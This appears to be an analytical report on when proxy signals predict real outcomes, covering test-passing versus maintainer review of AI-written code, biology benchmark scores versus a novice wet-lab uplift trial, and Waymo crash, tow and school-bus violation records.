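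Epoch's standard may also be hard for people to meet. Epoch would consider a task fit to automate only if a model scored 100% on the grading list, and some employees' first drafts would probably miss a few items too. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of human patches that their projects had already merged.

### Whether newer models narrow the gap

METR's study doesn't establish whether the gap is shrinking. Over the period it covers, scores from maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from tests, which suggests the gap was growing. But this difference is only weakly significant. It falls to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release, and it reverses for scikit-learn. The latest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. Its main improvement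 over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, so training can improve qualities that the tests don't measure.

Epoch's two rounds are more recent, and their results are mixed. Claude's score rose from 65% with Fable 5.1 to 82% with Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's stayed at 65% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, even though both developers' models rose on the benchmark index. The two rounds' tasks and grading may not be similar enough to compare, however. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, as in October, a few lucky or unlucky results could also account for much of the difference. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

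### Rewriting Bun

The best evidence that passing tests can be a strong sign that AI-written code is fit to use comes from Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code and that the translation took 11 days. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model that did the work.

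Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to the translation, then tried the guide on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked on the translation at the same time. Two more copies reviewed each change. They saw only the change itself and were instructed to assume it was wrong. The copies then fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the program from building, and kept correcting the code until it passed Bun's tests. Sumner monitored the process and changed the copies' instructions when something went wrong.

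In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely puts the cost of the rewrite at $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He thinks others could repeat the method if they had a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, were willing to spend heavily, and had tests so thorough that passing them shows the program works.

Passing the tests was stronger evidence for Bun than for a SWE-bench issue because Bun's tests covered more of what its users needed. They contain about a million checks on how the whole program behaves, while a SWE-bench issue has only the project's existing tests and those added with one small change. Few projects have tests as thorough as Bun's. The agents working on Bun also had a working original to copy and could try again after each failure, unlike the agents in METR's studies.

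Sumner also set a different standard from METR's maintainers. He asked for Rust code that closely followed the old Zig code, and planned to make it more like normal Rust later. A maintainer might reject a small patch written that way. The rewrite shows that agents can produce a large program that works, but it is weaker evidence that people will find the code easy to maintain. A company is also more likely to publish an account of a rewrite that succeeded than of one it abandoned.

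### From poor code to harm

METR and Epoch measured the quality of work, not harm. Maintainers can accept a patch that contains a security hole, and an ugly layout may never hurt anyone. Breaking other code in the project and failing to fix the problem are the reasons for rejection closest to harm, since users could run into either. To find out whether passing tests predicts harm, researchers would have to track AI-written and human-written code in use and count the crashes, data losses and security flaws each caused.

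Bun's history shows why such a count should include human code. Sumner wrote the first version himself before language models could help. Later, after every change, his team ran Bun's tests with a tool that detects memory errors. They also fed the program unusual inputs around the clock to look for crashes. Users still got versions with memory leaks and "use-after-free" bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Use-after-free bugs can crash a program and sometimes let attackers break in.

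Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rejects most code that contains such errors, so the switch catches some faults that his tests had missed, but not all. In one case the agents' translation compiled but would have freed the same memory twice, and a reviewing copy of Claude found the error by reading the code.

The new version has been in everyday use since 17 June 2026 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Sumner wrote that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed." Willison (2026) inspected his own copy and found signs of the Rust version, which supports Sumner's account of where the code is running. The lack of complaints suggests that the code has no glaring faults, but users would be slow to notice a small memory leak or a security hole.

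## Expert biology tests and the risk of misuse

When an AI agent's code passes its tests, people may trust the code too much. A high score on a biology test is a sign of danger, so it can instead lead people to overestimate the risk. A language model that can explain why a virology experiment failed might help a scientist develop a vaccine, but it might also help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Biological attacks are very rare, so AI companies have relied on tests of their models' knowledge to assess this risk.

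### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of questions about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a new language model's results, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which include images. Experts answered 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly, probably because practical laboratory knowledge is specialized.

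In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, Luca Righetti writes in an article for METR (2026). But the virologists answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly on average, so o3 could outperform nearly all of them and still often be wrong.

A virologist who scores high on an expert biology test has probably run many experiments, since that is how people learn the answers. They can also handle the equipment and see when something looks wrong. A model can learn the answers from text, but it can't do the physical lab work. For its knowledge to cause harm, someone has to ask it the right questions, spot its mistakes and do that work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares a high test score to memorizing a driver's manual, which doesn't necessarily predict how well someone drives.

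### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of whether this knowledge reaches beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report recruiting 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the participants worked without human guidance in a real laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

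The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

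The main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did, as did five in the internet group.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Core: keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
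| Core: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The cell task came closest, and its difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). The researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for how many they tested, so this result is only suggestive. The AI group also succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner.

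Hong and colleagues then split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence. A few people who start well will put their group ahead at every later step they reach.

### Why the result does not rule out an effect

The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The tasks were much harder than expected, and only nine of the 153 participants completed them. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

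If AI had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a change that large. It had about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

The confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in the internet group's favor to 6.9 in the AI group's. This rules out both the rise of more than 21 points that the researchers had planned for and the 15-point rise, from 12% to 27%, that subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) had predicted. But the predicted rise was a 2.25-fold increase, and the interval for the ratio of the success rates extends to 2.62, so AI could still have multiplied the success rate by as much as the forecasters expected. The ratio matters more for misuse, because doubling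 the share of would-be attackers who succeed would double the expected number of successful attacks, however small the share was to begin with.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance that it helps at all. This estimate is based on far more successes than the main outcome, but it assumes that AI helps in related ways across the tasks, and the researchers planned the analysis only after seeing the results. Overall, the trial suggests that AI most likely provides a modest benefit.

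### The case that written tests raise false alarms

Most of the experts and forecasters had expected a larger effect. Righetti, a senior author on the trial, reports that several lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. Their surprise is evidence that people had inferred too much from test scores.

Some of the trial's other results may explain why the models' knowledge helped participants so little. In the DNA task, models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show hand movements and healthy cells better than a chatbot can describe them. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced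 that AI would have helped them.

Some of this loss resembles what happened when members of the public asked chatbots about their symptoms. Still, novices can gain a lot from a model on written tasks. In a study by Scale Labs (a research group at Scale AI), SecureBio and two universities, novices with AI beat trained experts on several written biology benchmarks and consistently beat novices who could only search the internet. The two studies used different people and tasks, but together they suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the physical work, which a written test leaves out.

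Participants who succeeded in the trial would still be far from able to make a weapon, because they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters took this into account. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

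### The case that they warn early

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and both models and people's skill at using them have changed since. Even then, participants may have used them poorly. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Nobody in the group could study the subject between sessions, whereas a determined attacker would. For reasons like these, METR's article warns that trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world.

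People who used the AI system more did not succeed more often on the cell task. But those who were struggling may have asked it more questions, which would hide a benefit, so the result does not rule out that better use would have helped.

One trial also can't show how the benefit changes as scores rise. It supplies a single point for the equation *outcome = a + b × score*, and that point is rough because participants switched freely between models with different scores. Estimating *b* would take several trials with successive generations of models. Righetti proposes running one about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people able to run trials. Trials are also slow, and companies launched four new leading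 models while the first was under way.

Low scores on the written tests were easier to interpret than high ones. A model that knows less than the experts can't pass expert knowledge on to a novice, so companies could use a low score to help rule out the risk. They can no longer do this with most of these tests, because models now beat experts on them. A high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, but it is a reason for a company to start looking for other evidence.

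### The unequal costs of the two errors

How much evidence a company should wait for depends on what each error would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a model substantially raises the risk of an attack, *L* the expected loss from leaving it without safeguards if it does, and *C* the cost of unnecessary safeguards if it doesn't. Safeguards are worth having when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If *L* is, hypothetically, 100 times *C*, this holds whenever *p* is above about 1%. A trial that would probably have missed a doubling of the odds isn't enough evidence on its own to lower *p* to anywhere near 1%.

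This argument needs a limit, because a large enough imagined loss would justify restricting almost anything. False alarms also harm users. Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 hands some biology questions to a less capable model as a precaution, so some people with harmless questions have received worse answers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced changes that cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. It said users would notice the difference on everyday matters such as interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms.

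Better-aimed safeguards lower *C*, which makes them worth having at a lower *p*. Righetti argues that companies should build them before any trial proves the need, since they take months to develop and improve with use. He adds that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers if a later trial finds a danger. A developer can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download, so missing a real danger would do more harm.

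### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

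Anthropic bases its decisions on more than written tests. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, it used automated tests for each threshold, two trials that measured how much the model helped people, and red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities. It has since treated its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In June, Anthropic called this a "much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It made the same judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

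For Mythos 5.2 in November, the evidence was again mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model to write reports on two scenarios. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often cited research of little relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

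Companies can add safeguards for reasons other than a model crossing a threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial research can apply to use Mythos. A company that is unsure whether a warning sign is a false alarm can use this arrangement to restrict the riskiest uses and leave most others alone.

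Developers can change the thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 once concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now requires a model to replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording appears harder to meet, so it is difficult to compare a "not crossed" result from before the change with one from after it.

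### Whether the tests would catch a sudden change

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Each model does somewhat better than the last, and he wants Anthropic to say what result would have counted as reaching CB-2.

A calculation with invented figures shows how a test could miss a large jump in a team's chance of success. Suppose a project succeeds only if all five of its stages succeed. With a model's help, a team has a 90% chance of getting through each of four stages, but only a 5% chance at the fifth, which requires good judgment about which ideas will work. Its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 3%. If a new model raised the fifth figure to 90%, the overall chance would be about 59%. The two models would still get the same score on a test of the knowledge needed for the other four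 stages.

Graders found that Mythos 5.2's main weakness was judgment, so judgment is the ability to watch most closely, but it is hard to test. The trial by Hong and colleagues is of little help here because its participants were novices following established methods, whereas CB-2 concerns new weapons. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates, and in novel research nobody can specify beforehand exactly what would count as success.

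## Crash reports: what a reported crash or a tow means for a driverless car

Biological attacks are too rare to check a warning sign against, but car crashes are common enough for researchers to test directly whether driverless cars have fewer of them than people do. Researchers also use crashes to check other signs of bad driving, such as traffic violations and hard braking. But crash records were designed around human drivers, who decide whether to call the police and whether a damaged car can still get them home. A company that runs driverless cars makes both decisions differently.

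### What companies must report

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order, which requires a company to report a crash if its automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says the purpose is to find safety defects. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the reports alone don't give crash rates.

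Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact that caused damage. One report described a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) set a $1,000 threshold for most crashes that damage only property. A fall in the number of reports after that date could therefore be due to the new rule rather than better driving.

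Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 in damage, and many don't even then, often to avoid a higher insurance premium. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A company that fails to report a driverless car's crash can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day. A driverless fleet therefore produces more reports than human drivers would at the same level of danger. In the measurement equation, where a score depends on an intercept and a trait, this means the fleet has a higher intercept.

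### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to remove this difference. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They were left with 736 crashes after excluding incidents off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car.

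The researchers then read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79. They counted both groups, which together make up 22% of the total. The reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest, which suggests the judgments were sensible.

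Only Waymo published enough mileage to calculate a rate. Its driverless cars traveled about 50 million miles and had 64 of these crashes. The human figures come from police records for the same urban areas and years. Both sets of figures exclude freeways.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
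| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's overall crash rate is 60% to 75% below the human rate. The Austin result means very little because Waymo had only two crashes there, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. Waymo's true rate in Austin could have been between about one-eighth and nearly four times the human rate.

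Raw counts can also mislead badly. At the human rates in each city, people driving Waymo's miles would have had about 192 police-reported crashes. The fairer comparison counts only the Waymo crashes that the researchers judged a person would have reported, and by that count Waymo's driverless cars crashed a third as often as people. Before that judgment, the count was 372, which would make the cars seem to crash nearly twice as often as people.

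The result therefore depends on judgments about descriptions that companies wrote, often vaguely and with parts blacked out. But Waymo's crash rate would be as high as the human one only if the researchers had wrongly left out 128 of the 308 crashes they judged too minor, which is unlikely. A more important limit is that the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so the study doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive better than a sober and attentive person.

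### Waymo's own later figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in the same four cities and Atlanta. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. In Austin, where Waymo has driven 21 million miles, the company puts its injury crash rate 84% below the human one. IIHS used a different measure, but Waymo's figure suggests that the earlier Austin result was due to the tiny sample.

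The size of these reductions depends on the human benchmark, most of all in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. Waymo raises the human rate by nearly half to allow for unreported injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and risky. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, where Waymo's cars did not generally operate.

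Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the company's own benchmark but 47% below the IIHS benchmark. The IIHS comparison is biased against Waymo, because the company counts any alleged injury while the IIHS figure includes only injuries in crashes recorded by police. The true reduction probably lies between the two.

### The mix of crash types

Nobody can calculate crash rates for companies that keep their mileage private. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead examines what kinds of crashes automated cars have. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the categories that federal statisticians use for police-reported crashes, then compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human-driven ones. Because companies report such minor crashes, Jang tried several definitions of a serious crash and accepted a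 difference only if it appeared under all of them.

Two differences passed this test. The share of driverless crashes that involved only one vehicle, such as hitting a pole, was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of single-vehicle crashes per mile was 85% below the human rate, while its rate for all crashes was 68% below. The small share of single-vehicle crashes among Waymo's crashes therefore can't be explained by a high rate of other crashes.

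The single-vehicle result is also the more secure of the two because Jang could check the language model's sorting against coded fields in the reports. The model had put too many crashes in this category, and correcting its errors made the difference larger. He had no such check for turns across another vehicle's path. When he used the coded fields to count every crash that might have been of this type, the driverless share was still lower than the human share in most comparisons. It was higher when he adjusted the human crashes to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate.

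Jang also compared how often automated cars struck another vehicle in rear-end crashes with how often another vehicle struck them. The ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one strike for every eight times they were struck. Among human drivers as a whole, the ratio is 1, because each two-car rear-end crash involves one car that strikes and one that is struck.

Abrupt braking by automated cars could also lower that ratio, by causing more drivers to hit them from behind. The IIHS rates suggest that this is not the main explanation, at least for Waymo. Per mile, its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, though the second difference could be due to chance.

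For this calculation Jang used the coded point of contact, because the language model tended to follow the companies' wording. The coded data showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. A person or program that judges these crashes from the written descriptions alone may judge the company too favorably.

### An earlier finding about dusk and turning

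An earlier study seems to contradict Jang on turning. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 California crashes involving automated cars with five crashes of human-driven cars at a similar place, day and time. They report that the odds of a crash involving an automated car were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.99 times as high during a turn.

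The study included only crashes, so it has no data on how often cars drove at dusk or made turns without crashing, and its odds ratios can't be read as crash risks. The odds ratio of 5.25 means that, with the other factors held equal, dawn or dusk light was more typical of the automated cars' crashes than of the human drivers' crashes. It doesn't show that an automated car is five times as dangerous at dusk. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 10.8, probably because matching crashes by time of day left few groups in which the light differed.

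Abdel-Aty and Ding included some automated cars that a person was driving at the time, whereas Jang looked only at driverless operation. They also counted every kind of turn, while Jang's finding concerns turns across another vehicle's path. Automated cars could have relatively few crashes of that kind and still have many others while turning, for example if drivers behind them don't expect them to hesitate. The possible weakness at dusk deserves a new study that uses mileage broken down by time of day. Neither the federal reports nor Waymo's public comparison provides that breakdown.

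### Why a tow is a poor sign of a serious crash

A private car towed after a crash is usually too damaged to drive, so researchers can use tows to identify serious crashes. In the federal reports on automated cars from 2021 to 2026, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did.

Jang attributes the five-to-one gap to companies collecting any car that can't resume driving by itself. If a bump knocks a sensor out of position, a human driver could still drive the car home, but a driverless car may have to wait for a tow truck. Damage is an unlikely explanation, because the other vehicle usually hits the automated car, often while the automated car is standing still, and there is no obvious reason why the automated car should be damaged so much more.

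Counting these tows greatly increases the share of crashes classed as severe. Jang classed a crash as severe if it caused an injury that an officer would consider at least minor, set off an airbag or led to a tow. By that definition, 43% of the 2,450 automated-vehicle crashes in his data were severe. When he counted a tow only if it was the other vehicle's, the figure fell to 16%.

Some apparent dangers also disappeared when only the other vehicle's tows were included. With all tows included, crashes while backing up were 10.3 times as large a share of severe driverless crashes as of severe human ones. With only the other vehicle's tows, no severe backing crashes were left. Sideswipes between vehicles going the same way fell from 2.2 times the human share to 0.34 times. An engineer who trusted the first figures would have responded to a false alarm by looking for a fault in how the cars reverse.

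Under the federal order, companies have five days to report a crash that involves an automated driving system and leads to a tow, the same deadline as for a death. This makes some sense for a regulator looking for defects, since a car that can't move may be blocking a road, but a tow doesn't measure how hard anyone was hit.

### Empty cars and injury counts

Injury counts have a similar problem, because a driverless car may have nobody inside to injure. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of those involving cars with passengers.

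Jang found that 28% of severe crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so Jang estimated that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This estimate is rough because cars carrying passengers may drive on different streets and at different times than cars on their way to collect someone.

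Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, including cyclists and people in other cars. Its airbag data support a stronger argument, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent than in its human benchmark, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes per mile.

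Miles driven without a passenger affect how much someone reduces harm by choosing a driverless car. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. If a five-mile ride requires ten miles of driving, a crash rate 82% lower per mile becomes 64% lower per ride than driving the same five miles in your own car. That is still a large reduction, but it would shrink if cheap rides led people to travel more.

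### Deaths, other companies and new software

Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes, but it isn't yet enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, when an average human driver would have had about one. Over the 271 million miles in Waymo's later figures, an average human driver would have had about six. Even three fatal crashes over that distance would be weak evidence of a lower rate, since drivers with the average human rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. For this reason, Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category.

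The record also doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. Cruise, a former competitor, had 50 crashes that the IIHS researchers thought a person might have reported to the police, and Amazon's Zoox had ten, but without mileage nobody can say which company's cars crashed more often per mile. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, and to publish a single record for each crash.

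Waymo combines results from all its software versions, as researchers do with other safety technology, because splitting them leaves too few crashes to analyze. But an update can change how every car in the fleet drives. Waymo would probably notice if a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, because it would expect about 27 in 20 million miles instead of 13. It probably wouldn't notice a fivefold increase in crashes with serious injuries, because it would still expect only about one over that distance. The places and cars are also changing, as in July 2026 Waymo was preparing driverless operation in four more cities and had begun testing its system in a new model of car.

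Waiting for crashes is a slow way to discover a dangerous change, and it can miss a fault that has not yet hurt anyone, such as some Waymo cars failing to stop for school buses.

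## Traffic violations: Waymo and the school buses of Austin

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, at least on an ordinary two-lane road. In the 2025–26 school year, driverless Waymo cars broke this rule more than 20 times in Austin, Texas, without hitting anyone. Insurers expect people who break traffic rules to crash more often. Whether violations also predict crashes for Waymo depends on why they predict crashes for people.

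### Violations and crashes among human drivers

*Predicting Truck Crash Involvement* (Markus and Murray, 2022) is a study of 583,805 truck drivers by the American Transportation Research Institute, a trucking industry research body. Markus and Murray chose drivers whom officials had inspected in early 2019 and collected records of their violations, convictions and crashes from 2017 and 2018. They then tested each warning sign separately to see whether drivers who had it were more likely to crash later.

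| Sign in a truck driver's record | Increase in likelihood of a future crash |
|---|---|
| Violation for failing to yield right of way | 141% |
| Conviction for failing to signal | 116% |
| A past crash | 113% |
| Violation for reckless driving | 104% |
| Conviction for ignoring a traffic light | 55% |
| Violation for speeding | 47% |
| Any moving violation | 43% |

The offence most like passing a school bus was ignoring a warning light or flasher. A conviction for it was associated with a 243% increase, but too few drivers had one for the figure to be reliable.

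These increases start from a low base. About 6% of the drivers had a reported crash in the two years, or roughly 3% a year, so a 43% increase would raise the yearly risk to a little over 4%. The increases also vary between editions of the study. A reckless driving violation was associated with a 325% increase in the 2005 edition and 104% in the 2022 edition, while the increase for a past crash stayed between 74% and 113% throughout.

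Research on drivers in general has similar findings. *A systematic review of statistical models and outcomes* describes seven studies in which past offences predicted fatal and serious injury crashes. In one of them, speeding and drunk driving were the most important of 14 types of conviction. But *Predicting Crashes Using Traffic Offences*, a meta-analysis, warns that road safety practitioners commonly assume a fairly strong link between offences and crashes, which nobody had verified.

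Carelessness probably explains only part of the link between traffic violations and crashes. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* cites a federal study of why people illegally pass school buses. More than 30% did not care, 25% were in a hurry, 24% did not know the law and 12% were distracted. Drivers who are careless, rushed or distracted near a bus may well drive the same way elsewhere, but not knowing the school bus law should matter less away from buses. Mileage probably explains part of the link too, because people who drive more have more chances both to break rules and to crash. Markus and Murray's one-at-a-time test doesn't adjust for mileage.

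Violations can also indicate a company's crash risk. Markus and Murray describe a 1996 project in which trucking companies with higher citation rates had higher crash rates, and a 2001 analysis of 13,829 companies that found a similar link with drivers' convictions. This evidence is closer to Waymo's situation, since Waymo decides how all its cars drive. But the trucking companies employed human drivers, and there are far too few driverless car companies to repeat the analysis on them.

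### A software change in August 2025

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street next to a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. The agency noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

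Waymo's cars had been illegally passing school buses in Austin, where the school district has cameras on its fleet. By 20 November the district had documented 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. It asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when students usually travel, and NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), but Waymo kept its cars running.

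Waymo explained the violations in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to make room.

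This fault came from a feature meant to help buses. It has little in common with carelessness or haste, and it gives no reason to think the cars would also speed or tailgate.

Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a software correction, which reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. None of them had to leave the road, because they already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November.

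The August release may not explain every pass. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025. If any of them happened before the release, they had another cause.

### Passes after the correction

On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished updating its cars, one of them passed an Austin bus that was loading students. The district's police chief told Fox Business that the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*, 2025). Blad reports that on 19 December another Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a bus.

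The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose penalties, opened its own inquiry on 23 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives a preliminary account of a pass on 12 January. A bus had stopped on a four-lane street with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three human drivers then passed the bus from behind.

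The Waymo car sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for a reply, a fourth human driver passed the bus. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by another human driver. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people.

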